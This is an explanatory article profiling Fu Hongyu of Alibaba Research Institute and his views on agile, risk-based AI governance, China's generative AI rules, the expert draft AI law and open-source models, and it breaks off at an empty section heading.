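# Fu Hongyu of Alibaba Research Institute on AI regulation and open-source models

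## Who is Fu Hongyu, and what has he written?

Fu Hongyu (傅宏宇) is a Chinese policy researcher at Alibaba Group, the e-commerce and cloud computing company, who writes about how governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). He directs two centres at Alibaba Research Institute, or AliResearch (阿里研究院), the group's policy and economics research arm. He writes mainly in Chinese, often with university scholars. Much of his work concerns agile governance, the idea that regulators must start with incomplete knowledge of a new technology and should revise their rules as they, the firms and outside experts learn more. He also defends open-source AI, a loose term for software, tools, models or datasets that their makers publish for others to use or build on.

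### His posts

Fu held five posts in September 2025, according to *Fu Hongyu*, a one-page biography from the University of Hong Kong. At Alibaba, he directs AliResearch's AI Governance Center and its Data Economy Center, and is head researcher of the Alibaba Science and Technology Ethics Committee. He also teaches public administration as an adjunct associate professor at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, and is a researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for Industrial Development and Environmental Governance. He runs major projects for the National Social Science Fund, a state research funder, so his academic ties are more than honorary.

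Fu's Alibaba posts had not changed by the following summer. On 25 July 2026 he spoke to reporters in Chengdu during the digital week of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. One of them, the newspaper journalist Cai (蔡, 2026), listed all three posts in *阿里研究院人工智能治理中心主任傅宏宇*, describing the ethics post as head of the committee's research group. Cai did not mention the universities. Newspapers often omit such affiliations, so this is weak evidence that they had changed, but the academic posts are certain only for September 2025.

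The ethics committee deals with Alibaba's own conduct. When the group set it up, Alibaba Cloud said it would design an ethical framework for AI, with rules and accountability mechanisms for matters such as algorithms and privacy. Seven outside experts in technology, law and philosophy were to serve on it with Alibaba's researchers and its legal and compliance staff, under the group's chief technology officer.

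Fu's job at AliResearch evidently includes explaining Alibaba's approach to outsiders. In September 2025 a group of foreign and Chinese scholars, including professors from Ohio State and Sheffield and a director from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute, visited Alibaba's headquarters in Hangzhou. Fudan IGPP's *IGPP Organizes International Academic Delegation Visit to Alibaba Global Headquarters* (2025), an account by the Fudan University institute that arranged the trip, describes Fu welcoming the visitors, explaining his centre's mission and setting out Alibaba's philosophy of open-source AI. A colleague then used the company's own language model as the case study.

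### AliResearch and Alibaba's stake

AliResearch is a corporate think tank. Its staff write reports, publish articles through the institute's account on the messaging service WeChat, and work with universities. Besides Fu's centres, its policy units include the Policy and Regulation Research Center. CISS's *Gu Dengchen*, a profile from a Tsinghua centre for security studies, describes that center's director. Gu spent ten years at a government-affiliated think tank, then worked on trust and safety at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and in Alibaba's public policy division. The institute's staff can thus have experience of both government research and company policy work, and its output falls somewhere between the two.

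Alibaba has a direct interest in both of Fu's main subjects. It develops the Qwen (千问) family of language models and releases many of them as open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to an input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Users can then run the model on their own machines and train it further for a particular purpose.

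Alibaba publicly justifies this as a way to widen access. In *Why Open Weight?*, it argues that most small organisations and individual developers cannot afford to train a model with more than 100 billion parameters, but can build on one if Alibaba pays to train it and gives it away. Many of the models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use and modify them.

Alibaba also has a commercial case for open-source models, which its chairman, Joe Tsai, set out at a summit in Dubai described in Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026). He argued that a company that only develops models has trouble earning money from ones it gives away, while a "full-stack" company can earn money by also selling the computing on which models run. Alibaba Cloud quotes Tsai as saying that Qwen is open source, "but we also run our cloud business", and customers pay to train and run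 their models on Alibaba's machines. The cloud unit's revenue grew by 34% in the September quarter of 2025.

Alibaba also owns ModelScope (魔搭), an online platform where developers find such models. Its cloud unit launched the platform in November 2022. By the end of June 2025, ModelScope had 16 million users, up from 1 million in April 2023, and held over 70,000 models, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025). In his July 2026 interview, Fu named ModelScope and the American platform Hugging Face as communities where developers can cheaply adapt models to narrow uses.

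Alibaba is also among the companies that must obey the rules Fu writes about. It would gain if regulators treated open models leniently or let firms help work out the standards. This doesn't show that his arguments are wrong, and an employee of a large developer may well know better than most academics how burdensome a filing requirement is or where a safety test fails. But readers should know about the interest, and they can test each argument by asking whether it would persuade someone with no models to release and no cloud computing to sell.

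Tsai calls Qwen "open source", as do most people in the industry. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses the term more strictly. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, it observes that people often use "open weights" and "open-source AI" interchangeably, and that a model can carry an approved licence without meeting the Initiative's definition of open-source AI. The 2025 report that Fu helped to draft uses "open source" in the wide sense given at the start, so a good deal of what he defends as open source is, on the stricter view, open-weight.

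### How China regulates AI

China has regulated AI one technology at a time. The first set of rules, in force since March 2022, governs recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos, news or products a user sees. The second, in force since January 2023, covers "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound or video, including to make deepfakes. The third, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on 15 August 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

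The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, led the work on all three and issued them jointly with other ministries. It also runs the register where providers of influential services must file details of their algorithms. Its older job is regulating online content, and the rules reflect this.

The law firm Zhong Lun (2024) uses the example of a company offering a chatbot like ChatGPT in China to show how several sets of rules can apply to a single product. Under general rules on online content, content producers may not publish anything that endangers national security or opposes the basic principles of the constitution. Platforms have other duties, such as managing accounts, reviewing posts before publication and dealing with rumours. In Zhong Lun's analysis, the chatbot is both producer and platform, so both sets of duties apply. The deep synthesis rules also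 require the provider to use technical or human means to review what users type in and what the system generates.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in January 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*. They found no single AI statute above these layers, but fragmented laws, technical standards and separate frameworks for particular sectors. In their two case studies, autonomous driving and finance, local pilot projects came before national standards. Fu described a similar system in July 2026. According to Cai, he said that Chinese regulators draw clear red lines for companies, that supervision extends beyond the models to the services built on them, and that standards bodies quickly adopt good practice from industry.

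In May 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would work toward a general AI law, according to *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* by DigiChina, a Stanford University project that follows Chinese technology policy. Scholars responded with unofficial drafts. By 2024 most Chinese academics in the field favoured legislation but still disagreed considerably about its aims, structure and rules, according to the editors who introduced a symposium by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *人工智能法* ("Artificial Intelligence Law").

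Much of that dispute is about risk-based regulation, in which the rules are stricter for systems or uses that could do more harm. A spam filter would face different demands from a system that helps diagnose cancer, even if both used the same technology. One of the unofficial drafts applies this idea through a "negative list" of products that companies would need a permit to develop or offer. The authorities would draw up the list based on a product's importance and the damage its misuse could cause. For everything else, providers would only have to file information with the regulator.

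### His writings

That draft may well be partly Fu's work. HKU names him as a co-author of "China's Artificial Intelligence Law (expert suggestion draft)". The subtitle corresponds to 专家建议稿, the label on a text that a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released in August 2023. Its English version is DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The text is credited to the group, with no individual names. A second version followed in April 2024. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that the second version's drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company. HKU gives neither a date nor a version number, so Fu may have worked on either of these versions or on a later one.

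This text is easy to confuse with a rival, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a "scholars' suggestion draft" (学者建议稿) published in March 2024. The rival draft lists all seven of its drafters, and Fu is not among them. Neither text has legal force.

Fu's earliest work with a firm date is *应对不确定性挑战* ("Coping with Uncertainty Challenges"), a January 2023 journal article by Jia Kai, Zhao Jing and Fu (贾开、赵静、傅宏宇, 2023). It offers a theoretical definition of agile governance and appeared in a special section on governing algorithms in 图书情报知识, a library and information science journal. Jia and Zhao are Fu's recurring collaborators, so it is hard to say who first had a given idea in their shared work.

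Two research reports followed. *AI Security as a Global Public Good* (2024) treats AI safety as something that benefits every country and that one country can use without leaving less for the others. "Security" in the title translates 安全, which means both "safety" and "security", an ambiguity that affects Fu's whole subject. DigiChina's translators of the model law chose between the two case by case, using "security" for matters such as hacking, data protection or social stability, and "safety" for what the international research field calls AI safety.

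The second report is *Open-Source AI: The Value and Future of Cooperation* (2025). Fu was one of its drafters, and Alibaba's ModelScope platform supported the work. The report covers the value of open-source AI and China's experience with it, and ends with a call to action on "responsible" open-source AI.

Fu is the only named author on an article about algorithm impact assessment, a structured review of the effects an algorithm may have on people and society and of ways to reduce the harm. AliResearch posted Fu (2026), *算法影响评估的制度定位、机制模式与改革启示* (roughly, "Algorithm impact assessment: its institutional position, mechanisms and lessons for reform"), on WeChat on 24 April 2026. HKU had already listed a journal article on three basic issues of AI impact assessment, "Policies, Mechanism and Reform". The titles are not identical, but they are close enough that this could be one article, in which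 case it is older than the WeChat post.

The rest of his list gives only English titles, without dates or co-authors. It includes two more reports, *Generative AI Development and Governance* and *Sustainable Development and Governance of AI*. The journal articles are "Realising AI Transparency: Methods and Content", "Clear and Transparent Data Technology", "Generative AI Governance Model and Risk Analysis" and "Building a People-oriented AI Governance System". Judging by the titles, he has written about transparency and generative AI more than once, but his conclusions about either aren't clear from the list.

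The July 2026 interview and the impact assessment article present Fu's own views, while the 2023 article, the 2025 report and the draft law are joint work. Alibaba's statements about open weights are the company's views, even where he would agree with them. Views are hardest to attribute in papers that Alibaba signs as an institution. In *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI Governance and China's Approach"), a draft for comment, the Alibaba Group and a Tsinghua institute write that China's framework for generative AI will keep changing as the models and their uses develop. This is very close to agile governance as Fu describes it, but he did not sign the paper.

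## Why does he favour agile, risk-based governance?

Fu favours agile governance because, when a new kind of algorithm comes into use, often even the companies that built it can't yet tell what harm it will do. Any rule meant to settle the matter at once will therefore probably be wrong somewhere. Fu made this argument with Jia Kai and Zhao Jing in their January 2023 article.

### A third way

Jia, Zhao and Fu place agile governance between two older approaches. In tolerant self-regulation (包容性自规制), the state holds back and companies police themselves. In regulatory supervision (规制性监管), officials write the requirements and enforce them. The authors think neither copes well with a "rule-oriented shift" in the use of algorithms. They seem to mean that algorithms increasingly work as rules, for instance by determining which driver gets a fare or how many people see a post. Under self-regulation,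 companies are then making rules for the public with nobody checking them. If officials set fixed requirements instead, these may soon be out of date because companies can retrain their systems.

The authors say others had already accepted the importance of this third way but left the theory unclear. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, is closely associated with the idea. Interviewed for Sinica Podcast's *Agile Governance*, Xue argued that AI is unique partly because it changes so fast, with new frontier models now sometimes only weeks apart, and partly because it touches nearly every area of life. Foreign researchers have adopted the term too. In *A point–line–plane analysis of China's agile approach to AI governance*, Zhu (2026) treats Chinese policy as an agile attempt to reduce risk without holding back innovation.

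### Three kinds of uncertainty

Jia, Zhao and Fu identify three difficulties in governing algorithms: shared ignorance, unclear goals and dependence on relationships. Their remedies are collective learning, peer review, and feedback and iteration. They also study three cases: the risks of deep synthesis, the fairness of software that predicts crime, and responsibility for recommendation algorithms. The order suggests that each case illustrates one difficulty and one remedy, with deepfakes going with shared ignorance and collective learning. But the abstract doesn't make this pairing explicit, and its list of remedies ends with 等, which can mean "among others". A strict pairing would also be odd, since a regulator facing deepfakes needs feedback as much as collective learning.

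Shared ignorance (共同无知) means that nobody yet has the facts regulators need, and that people can only get them by using the technology and watching what happens. This is a stronger claim than the familiar complaint that officials don't understand technology. Jiang Xiaojuan (江小涓, 2025), a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, makes that complaint in *分布式AI治理* ("Distributed AI Governance"), arguing that regulators understand complex, particular settings far less well than the organisations and people working in them. If that were the only problem, a regulator could order companies to hand over the facts.

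Unclear goals are easiest to see in crime-risk assessment, where software estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. People want the software to be fair, but fairness has several definitions that can conflict. Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend. In each group, the software flags 60% of the future reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. By these measures it treats the groups alike, but it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in group A who would not reoffend (40%) and only 8 of the 80 in group B (10%).

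Better programming won't remove the conflict as long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the software raises some false alarms. So a regulator can't simply demand fairness. Somebody has to choose which measure of fairness matters most in a given court. Peer review, in which other specialists examine that choice and the reasons for it, is sensible when no official definition exists.

Dependence on relationships (关系依赖) is the vaguest of the three phrases, but it seems to describe cases like recommendation algorithms. What a user sees depends on the platform's code, what creators upload, what advertisers pay for and what the user has clicked on before. If a teenager ends up with a feed full of dieting videos, none of these produced the result alone, and a rule that assigns all the responsibility in advance will often assign it badly. Feedback would let regulators reassign duties once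 they see who could have prevented the harm.

### Deepfakes, step by step

The journal issue containing the article is dated 10 January 2023, the day China's deep synthesis rules took effect, so the authors wrote it before anyone could know how well the rules worked. In the article's terms, deepfake regulation would work roughly as follows.

Nobody can say at the start how much harm the technology will do, because much of it arises after release and a laboratory test of the model would miss most of that. Zhan Guobin and Chen Yifan (詹国彬、陈逸凡, 2025) describe how deepfake risk develops in *公共安全视角下深度伪造风险的概念模型与生成机理*. Companies commercialise the technology, and others use it to manipulate opinion. Cheap tools and platform algorithms speed up the spread, false content reinforces itself as it circulates, and the damage passes from one field to another.

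The regulator therefore begins with a few duties that it can already justify, such as the requirement in the deep synthesis rules that providers review inputs and outputs. Through these reviews, a provider also learns which requests get past its filters. If providers report what they find, the regulator can compare their reports and learn things that no single company could.

Then the regulator revises the rules. Jia, writing alone in an undated policy brief, *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑* (roughly, "Clarifying the logic of algorithm safety and impact assessment"), says China's later treatment of generative AI followed this pattern. The Interim Measures of August 2023 required safety assessments of some services, with little detail on what the assessments should cover. Six months later, the national cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document on assessing the training data, the model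 and the safeguards around it. It isn't binding, but Jia considers it the first substantive national guidance on assessing AI algorithms, and a starting point for later corrections.

The exchange of information is the weakest part of this approach, because a company has little reason to report its own failures if a fine follows. Xu Lei (徐磊), who defends a related "experimentalist" approach in *实验主义治理*, includes exemptions from liability among its mechanisms. An exemption would encourage companies to report failures, but it could leave people harmed by a deepfake with nobody to sue. Learning may also take a long time. In September 2026, Xin Yanyan and Wang Yibo of Fudan University were still warning that deepfakes were becoming a major source of risk, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?* (2026). This doesn't refute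 the agile approach, since the forgeries have also improved, but a policy of learning by doing ought to include some provision for people harmed in the meantime.

### Can companies plan under changing rules?

A different complaint, from companies, is that they can't prepare for rules that keep changing. Some supporters of agile governance share the worry. In *AIアルゴリズムの透明性について* ("On the Transparency of AI Algorithms"), Yuki, Okamoto and colleagues (結城東輝・岡本昌之ほか, 2023) say that when governments add rules each time an innovation causes trouble, it is like extending a building that has no blueprint. They argue that businesses can't foresee what will come next and that disclosure may become an empty formality. They propose a common list, with examples, of what to disclose about an algorithm, which leaves businesses some discretion over how much to reveal.

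The abstract of the 2023 article contains no reply to this objection. Jia comes closer in his brief, where he wants supporting rules to follow quickly to reduce uncertainty. But he also warns against treating the 2024 document as a "hard frame" around regulators and companies, although a hard frame is what a company's lawyers would want. The two aims would be easier to reconcile if revisions came on a schedule.

 

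Canada's government, for example, reviews its questionnaire for automated decision systems every two years, according to Jia, so those affected know the current questions and when they may change. Constant revision without such a timetable is hardest on small companies, whereas Alibaba has lawyers and a policy institute to keep up with the changes.

### Assessing an algorithm's impact

Collective learning needs a regular process, and algorithm impact assessment could provide one. Fu's April 2026 article is about such assessments, but its title doesn't show which form he prefers. Jia's brief discusses similar topics in detail and came from the Tsinghua centre where Fu is also a researcher, but it gives Jia's opinions, and Fu may disagree with some of them.

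Jia says traditional regulation responds to harmful outcomes, while an assessment deals with the process that leads to them. Developers record how they build and use an algorithm, and make changes if the findings are bad. Jia thinks this suits algorithms because their risks depend on where people use them, their workings are hard to explain, and their harms are probabilistic. For example, a lending algorithm that rejects slightly too many women may do real damage even if no applicant can prove that it wronged her.

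Jia compares three models. Environmental impact assessment sets stricter requirements for projects with larger effects, involves the public and requires a comparison of alternatives. Critics find it cumbersome for algorithms, and full publication could expose trade secrets. The European Union's data protection impact assessment relies more on cooperation. A company checks whether it needs an assessment, identifies the risks, reports to the regulator on ways to reduce them and consults the people concerned, but it can choose whether to publish the result.

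Since 2019, Canada has required public bodies to complete a questionnaire before they buy or use software for administrative decisions. It has more than 80 questions about the process, the data and the model. The answers produce a score that puts the system in one of four risk levels, and the results are public. A fixed list of questions is easy to apply, but it can miss problems that its writers didn't think of.

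For China, Jia wants companies or outside assessors to do most of the assessing, since they have the information and the resources. But he argues that under shared ignorance, unguided assessments may teach nobody much, so the state should set the opening questions. The 2024 document does this roughly as Canada does, with "compliant", "non-compliant" and "not applicable" as the possible results. Jia leaves some questions open, including what should happen after a "non-compliant" result. This is a bigger gap than the choice of model, because an assessment achieves little if failing it has no consequences.

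### Who checks the assessors?

Self-assessment also depends on the company's honesty. Selbst argues in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), a law journal article, that the assessments rely on expertise and information that only a system's creators have. IFOW, a British research institute, writes in its summary of the article that companies will therefore inevitably have some discretion, and that the rules can't work unless companies cooperate willingly. The danger is regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee.

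Jia raises the same worry about the European model, asking whether cooperation can survive regulatory capture when there is too little publicity and supervision. He leaves policymakers to find the balance, and the abstract of the 2023 article contains no answer either.

Fu's employer has an obvious interest here, but the argument from information doesn't depend on that interest, since Jiang, who works at a university, makes a version of the same argument. It is a good reason to ask companies what they know, but a much weaker reason to let them assess themselves.

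Publishing companies' reports would be one safeguard against regulatory capture, because outsiders could then see signs that a regulator had grown too close to a company. The title of Fu's article on AI transparency doesn't show whether he wants companies to inform the public or only the regulator.

### Grading rules by risk

The 2023 abstract contains no proposal to grade rules by risk. The clearest sign that Fu supports the idea is his part in the expert draft AI law, which includes a negative list. Impact assessment connects the two ideas, because its findings can determine how strict the rules should be. Zhang Chao and Chen Sha (2024) propose this for journalism in *论新闻生产算法影响评估机制的构建*. An assessor would identify whom a newsroom algorithm could harm, weigh several factors to set its risk level, and assign duties to match. In their view, the national rules concentrate on recommendation and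 deep synthesis algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and overlook other newsroom algorithms.

However, assessing every algorithm thoroughly would be wasteful. Wang Yuxiao, Wu Shaoqing and Zhang Jingyi (2024), of a Chinese telecommunications research academy and a ministry laboratory, argue in *算法影响评估制度的实践路径分析* that assessors should first sort algorithms by a preliminary estimate of risk. Assessors would then concentrate on complex machine-learning systems and how people use them, examining the input data, the results, the safeguards and the response to individuals who assert their rights. But a mistake in the preliminary sorting could keep a dangerous system from ever getting a full assessment.

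Risk grades also go out of date, which is why risk-based governance needs to be agile. A chatbot that only answers questions may deserve a low grade, and a higher one once it can act on a user's behalf. CDRF, a Chinese policy foundation, reports that Xue made a similar argument about AI agents in March 2026. He cited an evaluation in which researchers found security problems in 36.8% of 3,984 "skills", or add-ons, for the agent software OpenClaw. Xue wants regulators to look at what agents do as well as what they write, and to replace static controls with boundaries that can change.

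Some limits should still be firm. Jiang would leave most AI governance to communities of companies and other organisations that agree on common rules and are held to them by reputation, competition and technical checks, but wants the state to deal with AI that causes serious safety or ethical problems. When the possible harm is severe and hard to reverse, a regulator may have to forbid something before anyone has learned much about it.

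## What does he want from China's generative AI rules and a future AI law?

The best guide to what Fu wants from Chinese AI law is a draft statute that he wrote with 29 other people. It goes well beyond the rules that now bind companies such as Alibaba, the main set of which is the Interim Measures of 2023.

### What the Interim Measures require

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in mainland China. They exclude companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. The Measures therefore do not cover a laboratory training a model or a bank giving its staff an internal chatbot, but they do apply if the bank opens the chatbot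 to customers.

Under the Measures, supervision should be "inclusive and prudent" and vary by category and grade. This only outlines risk-based regulation, because the ministries still have to work out the grades.

The duties on content are much more specific. Under Article 4, providers must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that incites subversion, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, is obscene, or is both false and harmful. They must also take steps to prevent discrimination when they design algorithms, choose training data and run the service. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities.

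Training data must come from lawful sources and respect intellectual property, and a provider that uses personal information needs consent or another legal basis. Under a later national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, developers should have procedures for keeping out personal information and copyrighted works that they have no permission to use. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how fast they release models.

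Security assessment and algorithm filing apply only to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning they could sway what many people think or bring people together to act. By April 2024, providers had completed filings for 117 models, according to the Tsinghua–Alibaba paper on global AI governance.

### How the April 2023 draft changed

The internet regulator published a draft alone in April 2023 and the final text with six other government bodies in July. In *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (川島富士雄, 2025), on the balance between regulation and innovation in these rules, Kawashima Fujio of Kobe University describes a sharp turn from control towards innovation. The draft had covered development as well as the finished service. In *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development"), Duan, Cai and Jin (段志超、蔡克蒙、金今, 2023) of the law firm Han Kun say the exclusion added in the final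 text greatly reduced the burden on companies developing models. It also reassured businesses that wanted to use generative AI for internal work.

Zhong Lun's article-by-article comparison shows that the rules on training data were similarly relaxed. Under the draft, providers would have had to guarantee that their data was true, accurate, objective and diverse. Under the final text, they must take effective measures to improve it in these respects. Nobody can vouch for the truth of billions of web pages, so almost every developer would have breached the original duty.

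The draft also gave providers three months to retrain a model so that it would not repeat illegal output, but the final version dropped this deadline. The regulator also removed fines and the power to terminate a service, according to *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地*, a bulletin on the new Measures by the accounting firm PwC (2023). Officials can still suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious.

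The regulator was responding to comments on a proposal, before any company had operated under the rules. The episode shows that officials will listen to objections, but that is not enough to support Fu's theory of agile governance.

### What Fu approves of, and what he would change

In his July 2026 interview, Fu spoke favourably of the system as a whole, including its clear red lines and fast-moving standards bodies. His article on generative AI probably says more about individual provisions, but the title HKU lists doesn't show whether he thinks the filing requirement, for example, is too heavy.

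The draft law is indirect evidence of what he would change, because nobody outside the drafting group knows which clauses he wrote or argued against. But he put his name to it, so he probably accepts its main structure. The draft would add a dedicated regulator, a licensing system and rules on compensation, none of which are in the Interim Measures.

### Which draft did he co-write?

Fu worked on version 3.0 of the Model Law, the "expert suggestion draft" led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The public record for *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues), dated 28 June 2025, lists 30 creators, including "FU, Hongyu". Zhou Hui, a scholar at the academy, is listed first.

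The Tsinghua–Alibaba paper calls both the academy's draft and its rival from the China University of Political Science and Law "expert suggestion drafts" in its main text and "scholars' suggestion drafts" in a footnote, so the label alone would not have settled the question. But Fu isn't among the rival's named drafters.

He may have joined the project before version 3.0, because one company that MLex doesn't name took part in version 2.0, and it could have been Alibaba. The details below come mostly from version 1.0, which Fu's group later revised. He may have had no part in writing them.

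### Permits for some, filing for the rest

In DigiChina's translation, Version 1.0 would put a new National AI Office in charge of developing and managing AI. The office would draw up the negative list, and a company would need a permit before developing or offering anything on it.

If the list included software that diagnoses cancer, a company applying for approval would have to be a legal entity established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge, qualified safety staff, an ethics review system and an emergency plan. The office would check the application within ten working days and normally decide within 45 days, with a possible ten-day extension. The company would have to apply again if it later changed the risk by improving the software or selling it to a different group of users.

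A recipe chatbot would presumably be off the list, so its provider would only need to file contact details, the types of algorithm and a safety self-assessment within ten working days of launch. That is lighter than current practice as Wang and colleagues describe it, in which providers of certain algorithms register before they offer a service.

For listed products, however, the draft is far stricter than the Interim Measures. The permit covers research and development, so a laboratory the Measures don't cover could need permission before starting work. The criteria for listing are also odd. They are a product's importance to the economy and society, and the harm that would follow if someone attacked, tampered with or illegally used it. A biased hiring tool that works as built could harm thousands of applicants without clearly meeting these criteria.

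### Duties and liability

Version 1.0 separates developers, who only design, train and test AI, from providers, who offer it to others. Both must test for safety, guard against discrimination and run a risk management system. Providers must also keep their risk records for at least three years and audit their own compliance at least every two years. They must tell people when they are dealing with AI, and explain decisions that greatly affect them. If something goes wrong, the provider informs users and the authorities, while the developer checks whether the model is at fault and, if so, warns other providers.

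Developers of foundation models, the large general models on which others build, would also have to cut off customers who seriously break the law, publish an annual social responsibility report, and set up an independent supervisory body composed mainly of outsiders. Alibaba's ethics committee, which sits under the group's chief technology officer, might not qualify as such a body.

The liability rule reverses part of the usual burden of proof. A developer or provider that has failed in its duties must pay compensation for damage the AI causes unless it can prove it wasn't at fault. This helps an injured patient, who can hardly inspect the model. A serious violation could also bring a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue.

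But companies could avoid or reduce their liability in several ways. The office would publish a list of minor violations that it would not punish, and run a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which companies have reduced liability. A company that broke the law could avoid administrative punishment if evaluators found its compliance programme effective. Large companies would find that easier than start-ups would, since they already employ people to run such programmes.

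### From version 1.0 to version 3.0

The academy's team issued a first revision within weeks. *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), a notice by the law firm Akin Gump, says the September revision specified safety issues and how to distribute responsibilities.

Version 2.0 followed in April 2024. According to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), it clearly separated licensing for listed activities from registration for the rest, so that excessive compliance burdens would not disrupt the industry's expectations. This looks like a clarification, since Version 1.0 already had both tracks. Version 2.0 also covered open-source AI and intellectual property more fully, according to Global Times' report from the launch, *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024).

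Version 3.0, which carries Fu's name, came out at a legal forum on 29 March 2025, according to a Legal Daily article by Yang Xingfang (杨幸芳, 2025), *智能向善的新解法* ("A New Way to Direct AI Towards Good"). Zhou and colleagues say it keeps the negative list, builds ethics review into every stage of a system's life, and adds protections for whistleblowers and rights for end users. Small and medium-sized companies would get tax incentives and access to third-party evaluation.

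Its most important change for companies like Alibaba is a stronger "safe harbour" for generative AI, which shields a provider from liability if it has met set conditions. For example, if a user asks an image generator for a cartoon hero and gets a copy of a protected character, a provider that had taken the required precautions might not have to pay the copyright owner. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) reports that the update also sought clearer fair-use rules for training open-source foundation models, and measures on AI in medicine and finance.

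There are good reasons for a safe harbour when the user, the developer and the provider all contributed to an infringement. Zhou and colleagues present it as a way to balance innovation and accountability when causes are uncertain. Whether it does so depends on its conditions. If a provider only had to remove material after a complaint, the artist would have to find every copy.

The rival draft by Zhang and colleagues had addressed training data a year earlier. It would let developers train on copyrighted data without permission or payment if the use differed from the data's original purpose and did not unreasonably harm the owner, but they would have to mark the source conspicuously. The two drafts therefore dealt with some of the same problems, though their structures differed. Wang and colleagues, comparing the proposals before version 3.0 appeared, called the Model Law centralised and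 precautionary and the rival flexible and tiered. Their criticism carries some weight because all five of their names later appeared beside Fu's on the Model Law 3.0 list.

### Alibaba's own position

The Tsinghua–Alibaba paper, from mid-2024, is more wary of new regulation than the Model Law. Gu Dengchen and Liu Ming of Alibaba wrote it with two Tsinghua researchers, and Fu neither wrote nor reviewed it. The four writers argue that people excited about a new technology treat possible risks as if they had already arrived, and so regulate too much and too soon. They want an agile, flexible framework for newer forms of AI and would leave older forms under existing tools. They also argue that failing to develop is the greatest safety risk.

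The paper notes that academics have begun to think about an AI law, but doesn't ask for one. Fu's name on a bill with permits and large fines is therefore some evidence that he doesn't simply repeat the company's line. The evidence isn't strong, because the bill would require only a simple filing for anything not on its list, which might include most of Alibaba's products.

### One law or many?

China's State Council said in its 2024 legislative plan that it would submit a draft AI law to the national legislature's standing committee that year, according to Akin Gump. But China still had no such law in July 2026. The lawyer Kim Kyung-jin (김경진, 2026) collects 12 national statutes, on subjects ranging from cybersecurity and copyright to national defence, in *중국 정부의 인공지능 규정* ("The Chinese Government's AI Regulations"), which is current to 19 July, and none of them is a general AI law.

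Officials have kept adding separate rules instead. In December 2025, the internet regulator published draft measures on AI that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally with users. In a commentary on the draft, *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei (贾维恒、龙继伟, 2026) point out that without a dedicated AI law, the regulator had to base the measures on other legislation, including the Civil Code and the regulations protecting minors online.

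A general law could give all these rules common definitions and establish who is liable when AI causes harm. It could also create new licensing requirements. Under Chinese law, a ministry's rules cannot do this, so the negative list would need a statute or at least a State Council regulation.

Separate rules have the advantage of speed. The measures on human-like AI were out by the end of April 2026, about four months after the draft. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview of the rules, Xie Shipo, Ren Zhengqi and Zhou Langxi (解石坡、任正奇、周浪西, 2026) already describe China's regulatory system as basically formed. China is also adding technical standards quickly. By September 2025 it had issued 30 national AI standards and was working on 84 more, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Wang and colleagues favour legislating in phases, so that lawmakers can learn from local trials and particular industries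 before they fix general rules.

That advice fits Fu's theory of agile governance better than a 73-article statute does. The Model Law tries to address this by having an office periodically update the negative list, the part most likely to go out of date. Version 3.0 adds a check on whether new and existing rules still suit the technology. This would work for regulators, but companies would need warning of changes. Version 1.0 requires the office to publish the first list at least six months before the law takes effect but sets no notice period for later revisions, so a company could find that a product it had already launched now needed a permit.

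## Why does he defend open-source models, and how would he handle their risks?

Fu defends open-source models mainly because they let small companies use and adapt AI that they could not afford to build. In the July 2026 interview that Cai reported, he said a start-up that makes a breakthrough in one particular capability can quickly break a large company's technological monopoly. In *潮声丨开源，如何站上AI时代的C位？*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (吴柯沁、周旭辉等, 2026) describe a young company in Ningbo whose robots inspect dangerous goods at the port. Installing open models lets the company spend more of its money on what the robots do.

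Fu's fuller argument is in *Open-Source AI*, the July 2025 report, but he drafted it with seven others. Jia Kai and Zhao Jing are listed first, and one of the other co-drafters also works at AliResearch. Two Shanghai government departments, including the city's internet regulator, were the report's "guiding bodies".

### Why competition isn't enough

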